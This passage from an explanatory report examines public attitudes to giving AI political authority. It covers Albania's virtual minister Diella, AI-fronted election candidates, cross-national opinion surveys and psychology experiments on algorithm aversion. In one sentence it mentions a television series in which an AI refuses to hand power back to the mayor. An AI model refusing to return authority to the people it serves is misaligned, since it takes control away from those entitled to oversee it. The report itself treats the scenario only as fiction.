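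Some respondents may still have been inconsistent. People who want automated systems to get rid of traffic jams may not realise that a system for a whole district has to slow traffic on some streets to speed it up on others. Others may accept AI's authority as long as they do not notice it, as with a driver waiting at a red light in Tushino who will not know whether an engineer or a program kept it red.

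Authority can also move to AI without a law or a vote. Sobyanin said that the comfort and safety of millions of people depend in large part on decisions the city makes with its digital twin. If officials nearly always follow such a system's recommendations, they remain formally responsible, but the system makes most of the decisions. This could happen with courtyard repairs, for example, if an AI ranked the courtyards each spring and an official signed the list without reading it.

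## Albania's AI minister

An AI system called Diella has had the title of minister in Albania since September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama included it in his new cabinet. None of the programs that make small decisions in Moscow holds public office. «ИИнга» cites Diella as a real parallel to its story, but Rama says Diella makes no decisions.

### The assistant on the state portal

Diella, whose name comes from the Albanian word for sun, began as a guide to e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for certificates, permits and other state services. Rama announced it on Facebook on 19 January 2025. According to A2 CNN's *"Diella", Rama presents the new virtual assistant with voice and image* (2025), it would answer users' questions in simple language, with a voice and an image, and perform services for them. It appears on screen as a woman in the folk costume of Zadrima, a region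 in northern Albania. The actor Anila Bisha provided its face and voice.

*Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) reports that the state's information technology agency, AKSHI, built the chatbot with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft supplies OpenAI's language models through its cloud service, and AKSHI writes the scripts that guide the system's responses. If someone asks for a family certificate, for example, the model identifies the request and the script directs them to the right service. The portal's existing software then issues the document.

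By mid-2025 Diella had helped people obtain more than 36,000 documents, or roughly 200 a day. Moscow's voice assistant does similar work and handles about 100,000 enquiries a day, although many are simpler than a request for a document.

### What the appointment changed in law

Rama described Diella as a cabinet member who is "not present physically but has been created virtually", according to CP24's *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption* (2025). Albania's constitution lets anyone eligible for parliament become a minister, but only adult citizens are eligible, which rules out a program.

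President Bajram Begaj's decrees avoided this problem by giving the responsibility to Rama. The decree of 12 September 2025 appointed him prime minister and put him in charge of creating and running a virtual AI minister. A second decree, three days later, appointed the cabinet and included a sentence relating to Diella. Neither decree gave Diella any powers of its own. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) points out that Diella has no signature, so a person would have to sign any order or contract.

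Rama relied on this arrangement when he played a video of Diella in parliament on 18 September. Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reports that he gave it the floor during his own speaking time because the decree made it part of his responsibilities. The avatar's speech answered critics who had called Diella unconstitutional. Channels TV's *'I'm Not Here To Replace People,' Albania's AI Minister Speaks To Parliament* quotes the speech as saying that Diella's role was to help people, not to replace them. Opposition members protested, and the session ended after 25 minutes without the usual debate on the new government. Eighty-two members of Rama's Socialist Party voted in favour.

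Albanians elected that parliament in May, four months before the appointment, so the Socialists' victory is weak evidence that voters accept an AI minister.

### Public tenders and the steps left to people

Rama promised that Diella would help make public tenders "100% free of corruption". *President signs decrees for Rama's new cabinet and virtual minister*, in the Albanian Times, describes its task as overseeing public procurement. That description is almost as vague as "city management".

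In a typical tender, officials decide what to buy, write the requirements, collect bids, score them, sign a contract and check that the firm delivers. AI could help most with the scoring. It can read hundreds of pages, apply the same criteria to every firm and record each step, which would make it harder for an official to favour a relative's company.

The result still depends on who sets the criteria. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one firm offers to build a school for €10 million and gets 90 points out of 100 for quality. A second firm asks for €8 million and gets 70 points. The cheaper bid receives 100 points for price and the other receives 80 (8 ÷ 10 × 100). If price counts for 40% of the total, the first firm wins 86 to 82. If price counts for 70%, the second wins 91 to 83. A program can do either calculation without bias, but an official who can guess the bids can choose the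 winner by choosing the weights. An official could also write a requirement that only one firm meets, and a program that applied it correctly would reject all the others.

The government planned to transfer procurement work to Diella gradually. At a conference in Berlin in October 2025, Rama said that people would complete the final step and should make the final decision, according to Tirana Post's *Rama from Berlin*. (The article's English version mentions an AI-powered "prosecution system", almost certainly a mistranslation of "procurement".) This arrangement gives Diella the adviser role, and Rama described it as work in progress.

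At the same event, Rama announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 children, and this drew most of the attention. The children were to be digital assistants that would record parliamentary business and tell members what they had missed. The Socialists hold 83 of parliament's 140 seats, so the assistants were probably for Rama's own party.

Diella's documented uses are much more modest than what was promised. A month after the appointment, DW found that Diella still appeared on e-Albania as a smiling avatar that gave simple answers. According to Alfapress' *New York Times: Diella's creators accused of corruption*, the New York Times later concluded that nobody can measure how much Diella has reduced corruption. AKSHI may have tried Diella on real tenders, but outsiders could judge its effect only if the government published which tenders it examined, what it recommended and how often officials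 followed its advice.

### Objections and Rama's replies

The opposition Democratic Party objected that the decrees created a new ministerial structure with no basis in the constitution or law. The head of its parliamentary group, Gazment Bardhi, called Diella a "propaganda fantasy" that hid the government's thefts. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement.

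Other critics were more concerned about accountability. In *Albania's AI Turn*, Hasanaliaj (2026) asks who is in charge when algorithms shape decisions. Rama told a British radio station that Diella is his responsibility and argued that it has great potential to perform better than anyone, Euronews Albania reported. On another occasion he said, "Diella does not make decisions — we decide for her!" (Euronews Albania, *Rama Clarifies the Role of Virtual Minister Diella*). He limited its role to processing data and giving quick answers.

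This reply deals with part of the accountability problem, because voters can remove Rama. It also weakens his promise about corruption. If people make the final decision, a corrupt official can ignore the program's advice. The advice could still help if officials had to publish it and explain publicly whenever they passed over the recommended firm.

Bisha says her contract covered only the assistant on e-Albania, not a minister with her face. bne IntelliNews' *Albanian actor says government used her likeness for 'AI minister'* (2026) reported her lawsuit in February. She sued Rama, the Council of Ministers, AKSHI and a state-owned company, and asked the court to suspend the AI minister until a final ruling, according to Tirana Times. Her case concerns consent to the use of her image, so a victory would not settle whether a program can be a minister.

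### The Constitutional Court's ruling

Thirty-nine Democratic Party members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul the parts of the two decrees that concern Diella. The court rejected their request by a majority on 8 October 2026. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026) reproduces the announcement, in which the court describes the case as the first of its kind involving AI.

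The court can hear only certain types of case, and the judges decided that this one fitted none of the three they considered:

| Type of case | Why the court could not hear it |
|---|---|
| Whether a general legal rule is constitutional | The wording could affect Rama individually, but it was not a general rule and created no new powers or structures |
| A dispute between state bodies over their powers | The members of parliament were not a party to such a dispute |
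| Whether someone may hold a constitutional office | Whatever terms the decrees used, they did not concern an actual constitutional office-holder |

The government won and the decrees stay in force, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026). But it won partly because the judges did not regard Diella as a minister in the constitutional sense. If they had, they could have examined whether a program is eligible for the office, and the government's case would probably have been much harder to defend.

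The court also held that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. It published its full decision on 9 November, according to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). According to the headline of Koha Jonë's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e 39 deputetëve të PD për ministren virtuale* (2026), no new ministry is created, but Albanian Times had reported a year earlier that the decrees did create one.

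The ruling leaves some room for later challenges. A firm that lost a contract because of Diella's assessment might have a stronger case than the members of parliament did, since the decision would have affected it directly.

### The investigation of AKSHI

On Diella's first anniversary as a minister, the agency that built it was under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders, according to *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026), a report by the Spanish news agency EFE published in ABC Color. 24 Orë's *OCCRP: "Diella", ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit*, relaying a report by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, also mentions alleged cooperation with a criminal group.

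These allegations are about the agency and do not show that anyone used Diella to rig a tender. But they expose a weakness in the argument, also made by SuperJob's respondents, that a program cannot take bribes. Someone who wanted a contract could bribe the people who write the program's scripts or enter its data. Changing the scripts could affect hundreds of tenders, whereas bribing a committee usually affects one.

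Software can keep a record of who changed what. An outside auditor could compare the versions of a script or rerun old bids to see whether the winner changes. Such checks would work only if the auditor did not depend on AKSHI. Most residents in the St Petersburg survey wanted independent oversight of this kind, and the Albanian case is a good argument for it.

### Diella's status in late 2026

The «ИИнга» screenwriters told Московская правда that Albania "had" its own AI minister. The newspaper published the remark on 10 November 2026, one day after the Constitutional Court released the full decision that left the decrees in force. The past tense suggests that the experiment is over, which conflicts with that decision, but the screenwriters may only have meant that such a case had occurred.

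Rama was also still promoting the project. In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 25 September, he presented Albania as the first country to introduce an AI tool of this kind, Zëri reported. He said the government had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable. Diella was used to help people access public services before it became a minister.

### AI candidates for mayor and parliament

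Several people have tried to bring AI into office through an election. In each of these cases, the legal candidate was a person:

| Election | AI in the campaign | Who would have held the office in law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor of Tama, Japan, 2018 | An "AI mayor", shown as a robot on posters | Michihito Matsuda | Third place, with about 4,000 votes |
| Mayor of Cheyenne, United States, 2024 | VIC, a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology | Victor Miller | About 3% in the primary |
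| British parliament, Brighton Pavilion, 2024 | AI Steve, an avatar that discussed policy with voters | Steve Endacott | 179 votes |

Miller went furthest, promising to let VIC make the decisions while he did the parts of the job that need a human being. Legally, the decisions would still have been his, so he could have ignored the chatbot, and voters could not have forced him to obey it. The plan also depended on OpenAI, a company that nobody in Cheyenne had elected. During the campaign, OpenAI shut down his access to the chatbot because it had broken the company's rules on political use.

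Endacott planned to attend parliament himself and use AI Steve to collect voters' opinions and develop policies from them. His AI was closer to an adviser, although he too promised to follow the results.

The low votes don't reliably measure how people feel about AI in power. All three men were outsiders without a large party behind them, and such candidates often do badly whatever they propose. Voters also had to judge the candidate and the chatbot together.

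### A minister's title and a minister's powers

Miller would have been mayor in title while AI made the decisions. Rama gave AI the title of minister but left the decisions to people. Moscow's adaptive traffic lights make decisions within limits that engineers set, but they have no title. None of these governments has given AI both a high office and the power to act in it without a person's approval.

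The Kino Mail and Start question comes closest to describing that combination, if respondents took "city management" to mean the mayor's job. Diella is therefore a poor example of what the 77% refused. Someone who would never let AI run a city could still accept a chatbot that helps people find certificates and helps officials check bids. The 82% in VCIOM's July survey who wanted AI only as a helper would probably have little objection to Diella's role as Rama describes it.

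Albania's experience cannot show whether the respondents were right to refuse. Diella has not done a minister's job, so nobody can compare its performance with a person's. It also has no authority, so it could not refuse to hand power back to Rama, as AInga does in the series when the mayor comes back from holiday.

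## Surveys in other countries on giving AI political power

In January 2021 about half of respondents in nine European countries favoured giving some of their parliament's seats to an algorithm. But in most later surveys outside Russia, people rejected AI in positions of authority, sometimes by larger majorities than the 77% of Russian respondents who would not let AI run a city.

### IE University's survey of 2021

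IE University, a private university in Spain, surveys Europeans about technology every year. Its *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021) covered 2,769 adults in 11 countries, including China and the United States. The samples matched each population by age and sex, but they were opt-in, because the survey company Netquest and its partners had recruited people through social media, mailings and referrals.

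Respondents considered a proposal to reduce the number of parliamentarians in their country and give those seats to an AI algorithm "that would have access to your data to maximise your interests". These are the shares in favour:

| Country | Strongly or somewhat in favour |
|---|---|
| China | 75% |
| Spain | 66% |
| Italy | 59% |
| Estonia | 56% |
| Poland | 55% |
| France | 52% |
| Sweden | 47% |
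| Germany | 46% |
| Netherlands | 44% |
| United States | 40% |
| United Kingdom | 31% |

The European figure was 51%, but only 16% were strongly in favour. Support was above 60% among people aged 25 to 34, while most of those over 55 were against. The 51% matches a simple average of the nine European countries, in which Estonia counts as much as Germany. Weighting the countries by population would give about 50%, so the majority depends on the method of averaging. The national samples averaged about 250 people. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about six points, so the gap between France and Sweden could be due to chance, though the gap between Spain and the United Kingdom is far too large for that.

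The result surprised people partly because IE University had found much less support in 2019. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) reports that only a quarter of Europeans in that earlier survey wanted AI to make policy decisions instead of politicians. Opinion may have changed by 2021, but the surveys also asked different questions. The 2019 survey asked about AI making decisions in place of politicians, while the 2021 survey asked about giving AI an unstated number of seats in a parliament, where people could presumably outvote it.

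IE University's press release, *1 in 2 Europeans want to replace national MPs with robots*, made the result sound more radical by leaving out that the question was about reducing the number of parliamentarians. Some journalists were appalled. The Next Web's headline began *Majority of Europeans would replace government with AI* and ended "oof, they're so wrong".

The political scientist Pascal König made a more serious criticism in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government* (2022), arguing that people may have agreed because they wanted a smaller parliament. The question combined two proposals, and someone who disliked politicians could support a smaller parliament without caring much about the other proposal. The phrase about maximising people's interests also implied a good result, although the mention of personal data may have put some people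 off.

König asked 1,115 people from a German online panel to rate six uses of AI on a five-point scale. Only routine administrative tasks scored above the midpoint. Support was lower for uses that gave AI more authority, and only about 10% gave a score of three or more to AI making decisions in place of politicians. By contrast, 46% of Germans in IE University's survey had favoured the algorithm in parliament.

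IE University also told respondents that AI often surpasses humans in accuracy and asked whether they would rather have a person or AI decide on their welfare payments. Only 30% of Europeans chose AI, so at least 21% must have wanted an algorithm in parliament but a person to decide on their benefits. Surveys by SuperJob and the Higher School of Economics showed a similar contradiction in Russia the same year, and in both places AI was most popular as a replacement for politicians.

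### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

IE University has since asked a question much closer to the one about the city. Its *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025) surveyed 3,010 adults in ten European countries in October 2025, again drawn from opt-in panels, and asked them to choose between a human boss who sometimes makes mistakes and a flawless AI boss. Overall, 90.3% chose the human, and at least 84% did so in every country.

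This refusal is even stronger than the Russian one, because people rejected a flawless AI, not just one that does the job better than a person. A boss has less power than a mayor, but people deal with their boss every day and may want someone who can sympathise or make an exception. Some may also have been unable to imagine a flawless AI. Quinnipiac University (2026) found the same preference in medicine, where most Americans would want a person involved in reading scans even if AI proved more accurate.

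Europeans are much more supportive of AI when it has a narrow task. In a 2024 survey by IE University, 77% supported using it to optimise city traffic, which fits VCIOM's results on technological cities in Russia.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation that studies how the public could help govern AI, asked most directly about giving AI political authority. It runs the Global Dialogues, online surveys in which participants also vote on each other's arguments. In the ninth round, in 2026, the project asked 1,103 participants in 69 countries to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even then, 65.8% said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence.

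The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Two thirds were under 35, and most lived in cities and were used to digital technology. If young people are more open to AI in government, as they were in IE University's survey, a representative sample would have refused more often. But the word "never" probably reduced refusals, because someone could oppose AI making the rules today and still accept it in 20 years.

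When the project asked how participants would most like their community to make decisions, 3.7% wanted an AI to decide on their behalf, 8.4% wanted another person to do so, and 49.7% wanted an AI that helped them understand the issues while they decided themselves. People may therefore oppose AI in power partly because they don't want anyone else to decide for them. The Russian question couldn't show this because it offered only AI or a person in charge of the city.

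In every demographic group, at least 45% of participants accepted the argument that humans should decide because they are the ones affected, whereas AI "is not affected at all". This argument is about legitimacy, so making AI more accurate would not resolve it.

Answers in American surveys depend heavily on the wording of the question. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) describes the Pew survey that VCIOM later repeated in Russia. Pew recruits its panel by random sampling of home addresses, which makes this the most reliable of the foreign surveys. In it, 60% wanted AI to have no role in decisions on how to govern the country, 23% accepted a small role and 4% a big one.

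A few months later, Rasmussen Reports asked voters about a much bigger role for AI and found much more support. It polled 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39 by telephone and online for the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank. It asked whether, "if AI continues to improve", they would support taking power from most human lawmakers and giving an advanced AI control of most policy decisions (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025). According to Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power*, 41% were in favour and 49% against.

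Youth alone cannot explain the difference. Americans under 40 make up a little more than a third of adults, so even if everyone in Pew's 4% had been that young, they would have been only about 11% of their age group. Rasmussen assumed in its question that AI would improve, and did not offer a small role for AI as an answer. Some respondents may also have agreed without much thought, since support was almost as high for the far more drastic proposals of letting AI determine people's rights (36%) and control the world's largest militaries (35%). Pew's researchers also found that young Americans give many false answers in opt-in polls, and some of Rasmussen's respondents answered online.

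In a larger survey in July 2026, researchers led by Rutgers University asked 5,154 American adults separately about letting AI assist with decisions and letting it make the final ones. They used an opt-in sample, weighted to match the population. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% had used a major AI tool. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on parole, hiring, loans, college admission or priority for a medical procedure. Parole is the decision most closely tied to government, and 26% would let AI assist with it.

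The table compares these results with the Russian one. Where a pollster published only the share who accepted AI, the figure in the table is the share of everyone else, including the undecided.

| Survey | People | What they rejected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rutgers, 2026 | American adults | Unsupervised final decisions by AI on parole, loans and similar matters | Over 90% |
| IE University, 2025 | Adults in ten European countries | A flawless AI boss | 90% |
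| Kino Mail and Start, 2026 | Almost 6,000 Russian respondents | AI running a city, even if it did better | 77% |
| Collective Intelligence Project, 2026 | Participants in 69 countries | AI ever deciding common rules, even if more accurate | 66% |
| Kennedy and colleagues, 2025 | American adults | Any role for AI in decisions on governing the country | 60% |
| Rasmussen Reports, 2025 | Likely American voters under 40 | AI control of most policy decisions | 49% |
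| IE University, 2021 | Adults in nine European countries | An algorithm in some parliamentary seats | 49% |

The Russian figure is well inside the foreign range, so it does not need a specifically Russian explanation. Nobody has asked the same question of comparable samples in several countries, so Russians could still be somewhat more or less willing than other people to let AI run a city. VCIOM came closest when it repeated Pew's question about governing the country, and the Russian and American results differed by one point.

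### Trust in AI and acceptance of its authority

General trust in AI varies far more between countries. ANR-Lab, a research group at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, cites the 2025 Edelman Trust Barometer, a yearly survey by a public relations firm, in which 72% of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. Trust in AI is different from acceptance of its authority, so these figures don't measure how willing people are to be governed by AI, but IE University's survey does show a large gap in the same direction.

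The largest international study, by the consultancy KPMG and the University of Melbourne, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) describes its measure of trust, which used seven questions, including whether people would rely on information from an AI system or share information about themselves so that it could do something for them. Someone could answer yes to both without wanting AI to set taxes. The study also asked how far people approved of the use of AI. That question is closer to whether AI should have political power, but it doesn't distinguish AI that gives advice from AI that makes decisions.

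The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 58% of participants trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. A smaller share, 37%, believed AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government, according to Agnew, the project's research director, and the figure was 36.6% in 2026.

(The project's publications disagree on this point. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, a review of the year, gives 58% as the share who expected better decisions from AI than from local elected representatives. The review probably attached the trust figure to the wrong statement, since the lower figure appears in several other accounts.)

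If the same people answered both questions in 2026, at least 33% of participants thought AI could make better decisions than their representatives but did not choose to have it decide for their community. This combination is probably also common among the Russians who refused a better-run city.

### Whether distrust of politicians makes AI more acceptable

A popular explanation for support for AI in government is that people have lost faith in politicians. Sharecast News' *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* (2021) reports that Oscar Jonsson, academic director of the centre that ran IE University's 2021 survey, attributed the survey's result to a decades-long decline of belief in democracy. Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute explained the American poll similarly, saying that young voters consider their institutions so broken that AI could hardly make things worse.

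The Global Dialogues participants trusted chatbots more than politicians, and almost half of those in the ninth round felt that their views would not change community decisions. Europeans in IE University's survey chose ending corruption as the most important step to improve their belief in democracy. An algorithm that takes no bribes would presumably appeal to people with these views, as it did to SuperJob's respondents.

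But distrust of politicians does not explain the differences between countries in that survey well. The British also ranked corruption first, yet they were the least willing to give seats to an algorithm. Support was highest in China, where surveys usually find high trust in the government, though people there may be reluctant to admit distrust. To support giving AI power, people who reject politicians must also believe that it would be fairer, and many do not. YouGov (2026) found that in spring 2026, 32% of Americans trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make unbiased decisions, while 56% trusted it little or not at all.

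Kiss and Rosa-García compared the KPMG and Melbourne results with an index of democracy and found that people in less democratic countries accept and trust AI more. The difference shrank when they accounted for age, education, income and knowledge of AI, and for trust it was no longer statistically significant. People in these countries may be more open to AI because they distrust bad governments, or because they are used to obeying an authority that does not explain itself and will accept the same from a program. Kiss and Rosa-García cite a study of eight European countries that fits the second explanation. It found that people in flawed democracies trusted their governments more than people in full democracies did, and also had a more positive attitude to AI.

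Comparisons between countries cannot establish whether people who distrust politicians are more likely to support AI in government, because they do not show which people in each country support it. In an invented example, 70% of people in country A distrust politicians, compared with 30% in country B. In A, 45% of distrustful people and 60% of trusting people support AI in government. In B, 25% of distrustful people and 40% of trusting people do. Overall support is about 50% in A and 36% in B, so the country with more distrust has more support for AI, even though distrustful people are less likely to support it in both countries. Some other difference between the countries, such as age or experience with AI, has raised support in both groups in A.

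König avoided this problem by comparing individuals in one country. Germans who were dissatisfied with democracy were slightly more open to AI making decisions in place of politicians, but the link was weak, and other measures of political discontent explained little more. People with a populist idea of democracy, who think politics should directly carry out the will of the people, were less willing to accept this. General optimism about AI mattered more than discontent, especially for uses in administration.

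Other research suggests that distrust of a government can extend to its AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a study which found that trust transfers between political leaders, local government and the AI systems that governments use. This makes sense if people expect the government to control the AI. A resident who thinks the mayor is corrupt may also distrust the mayor's software, and the investigation of the agency behind Diella is unlikely to reassure them. In the survey for *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), trust in government averaged only 3.0 on a seven-point scale, and 49% of answers favoured less AI in government while 19% favoured more. These figures do not show whether the most distrustful respondents were the ones who wanted less AI.

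In late 2024, when the US president was a Democrat, the Rutgers researchers found that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, with a Republican in office, the figures were 44% and 56%. Confidence had fallen among Democrats and risen among Republicans, perhaps because voters associated AI companies with the new administration. If distrust of those in power made AI attractive, we would expect the opposite.

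## Experiments on why people refuse a better algorithm

Algorithm aversion is psychologists' term for preferring a human's decision to an algorithm's even though the algorithm performs better. In this research, an algorithm is any fixed procedure for turning data into an answer, and many of the experiments used simple statistical formulas. The 77% of Kino Mail and Start respondents who would not let a better-performing AI run a city fit the definition if they believed it would perform better. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) also describes a weaker form, in which people prefer humans without clear evidence about who performs better. Respondents who ignored the "even if" in the question would fit this weaker form.

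Respondents could have refused to let AI run their city for four reasons. They may not have believed that AI would do better. They may think that moral decisions require a mind that can understand and feel. They may fear losing control and having no way to appeal its decisions. Or they may deny that a machine has the right to govern, however well it does so. Experiments can help separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to versions of a situation that differ in one respect.

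### Seeing the algorithm make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which participants could earn money for accurate forecasts. In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory played admissions officers at a business school. They used data on real past students, such as test scores and work experience, to predict how well each had done compared with classmates. A statistical model used the same data to predict the same outcomes.

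The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the correct answers, another saw the model's forecasts with the correct answers, a third did both, and the fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the accuracy of their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students. Each sufficiently accurate forecast earned a dollar.

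The model was the better choice for every group and would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. But people who had watched it make forecasts were much less likely to choose it. The published test results imply a correlation of about 0.38 between seeing both sets of forecasts and rejecting the model, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one.

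In a larger experiment, 1,036 online participants ranked American states by number of airline passengers. Their errors were almost twice as large as the model's, but seeing the model's errors still made them less willing to use it. The effect was weaker here, with a correlation of about 0.15.

Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. In three of the four experiments that allowed a comparison, even these people chose the model less often than people who had never seen its forecasts. In the fourth, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

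Participants judged the model's mistakes more harshly than their own. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was a little over 3 on a five-point scale among people who had not seen it work, and about 2.6 among those who had. Participants' confidence in their own forecasts did not fall significantly after they saw their errors, which were larger than the model's. People also greatly overestimated the model's accuracy. In the airline experiment, participants without practice thought it would place about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only six right.

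An AI that ran a city would make visible mistakes too, and residents might turn against it even if the previous administration had made more. But the survey respondents had never seen an AI run a city, so these experiments are better evidence of how support could collapse after a failure than of why 77% refused in advance.

### Algorithm appreciation

Before they see an algorithm fail, people often prefer it. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them advice and let them guess again. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below the true weight. Some participants read that it came from other people and some that it came from an algorithm. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm had simply averaged earlier guesses. The researchers then measured how far each person moved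 towards the advice:

weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

Someone who first guessed 143 pounds, was advised 163 and then answered 153 would have moved 10 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, for a score of 0.5. The average score was 0.45 for advice from the algorithm and 0.30 for advice from people. The difference between the two averages, divided by the typical spread of answers, was 0.42. Researchers usually call this measure of effect size, Cohen's d, small at 0.2, medium at 0.5 and large at 0.8.

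The result was similar when people predicted the chart position of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 against 0.26). The team also asked 119 academics, most of them from a mailing list of decision researchers, to predict the result of the attractiveness experiment, and on average they expected the opposite.

The algorithm was only an adviser in these tasks. Logg and colleagues came closer to giving it the decision in another experiment, which used the airline task and let 403 people choose whose estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. Some apparent aversion to algorithms may therefore be overconfidence in one's own judgment. This matters little for the survey, because almost no respondents could have imagined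 themselves as the mayor the AI would replace.

These results are compatible with the earlier ones, because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. The tasks also had correct answers, and people lost at most a small bonus for a wrong answer. An AI running a city would have to decide how many kindergartens to build, and nobody could check its decision against a correct answer afterwards.

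### Moral decisions with good outcomes

*People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies of decisions with much higher stakes, with participants from the United States and Canada. In one, 240 people read that either a supercomputer or a committee decided which prisoners to release on parole, and rated how acceptable this was on a five-point scale. The committee scored 3.42 and the computer 1.80, a very large difference (effect size 1.61).

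In other studies, Bigman and Gray revealed the outcome, because participants might have assumed that the computer would make worse decisions. One scenario concerned an injured child who would probably be paralysed without a risky operation. Either a doctor or a computer decided to operate, and the child recovered completely. The 214 participants still found the decision less acceptable when the computer made it (2.71) than when the doctor did (3.43), an effect size of 0.62. In an earlier version the child died, and the effect size was 0.79.

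A study of drone strikes compared good and bad outcomes. Success made the decision more acceptable whether an officer or a computer had made it, but it did not significantly narrow the gap in acceptability between the officer's decisions and the computer's.

A reckless decision can turn out well, so a good outcome does not prove that the decision-maker is reliable. In their last study, Bigman and Gray therefore told 201 people the success rates of the doctor and the computer and asked them to choose one to make the decision about the child. When both had a success rate of 75%, only 7% of people chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95% and the doctor's stayed at 75%, 72% chose the computer.

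That is almost the reverse of the Russian result, although the survey also compared AI with a person. The study gave precise success rates, whereas "better" in the survey could mean many things. The study also asked about only one kind of decision, with a clear measure of success, and someone can let a computer decide on an operation without wanting it to set their taxes for years.

The advantage disappeared when people did not have to choose. Another 409 participants rated either the doctor or the computer alone, after reading its success rate and the average for doctors. They did not find either significantly more acceptable at a 95% success rate than at 75%. People may need to compare options side by side before they give much weight to better performance.

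Bigman and Gray think people object partly because machines seem to lack a mind. Participants rated the computers as less able to think than the human decision-makers, and as almost unable to feel. These ratings statistically accounted for much of the aversion in several studies. But when a computer described its emotions in an expressive voice, people found its decision no more acceptable than when it spoke flatly and denied having any. The studies did not include everyday decisions for comparison, so they cannot show whether people objected to the moral character of the decisions or only to the high stakes.

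### A small amount of control

In their follow-up, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could correct it. Participants predicted how high school students had ranked on a mathematics test, and the researchers told them that a model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They could use their own forecasts or the model's, with different limits on how far they could change the latter. The table gives the share who chose the model among 288 people in a laboratory and 816 people online:

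| Permitted changes to the model's forecasts | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Replace 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | Not tested |
| Adjust each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 5 percentiles | Not tested | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 2 percentiles | Not tested | 68% |

Almost as many people chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts by two percentiles as when they could adjust them by ten, even though two percentiles can hardly correct a model with an average error of 17.5. Participants apparently wanted some control but did not need much. They also made more accurate forecasts when they could adjust the model, because more of them used it.

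If a very small amount of control makes people accept an algorithm, a city could win residents over with an appeals procedure that almost never changes a decision.

The participants could adjust forecasts that determined their own pay, whereas in a city with an AI adviser an official would have that power, and residents would depend on the official to use it well. One of Bigman and Gray's studies is closer to the residents' situation. Of 100 people asked who should decide about the child's operation, 4 chose the computer, 32 the doctor alone and 64 the doctor with the computer's advice. None of these options gave the people themselves any control, yet most accepted a machine's advice when a doctor had the final say.

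### Politicians, AI and both together

Politicians need a mandate as well as the expertise that doctors and forecasters need. *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (Starke and Lünich, 2020) tested how AI affects legitimacy, using the European Union's budget as its example. Setting a budget is much closer to running a city than forecasting is, because it divides money between purposes on which people disagree.

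The 572 respondents judged three arrangements: politicians deciding alone, AI deciding alone, and politicians choosing among AI's suggestions. Starke and Lünich measured three kinds of legitimacy: input (whether decisions respond to citizens' wishes), throughput (whether the process is fair and transparent), and output (whether the results are good).

Politicians deciding alone had the most input legitimacy. The researchers found no difference between politicians alone and politicians with AI in the legitimacy of the process or the results. Respondents tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. Some may also have doubted that AI could draw up a good budget, so the experiment does not fully separate views on legitimacy from doubts about the technology. But AI's suggestions did not make the results seem worse when politicians chose among them, so respondents probably had no general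 objection to AI's work on the budget.

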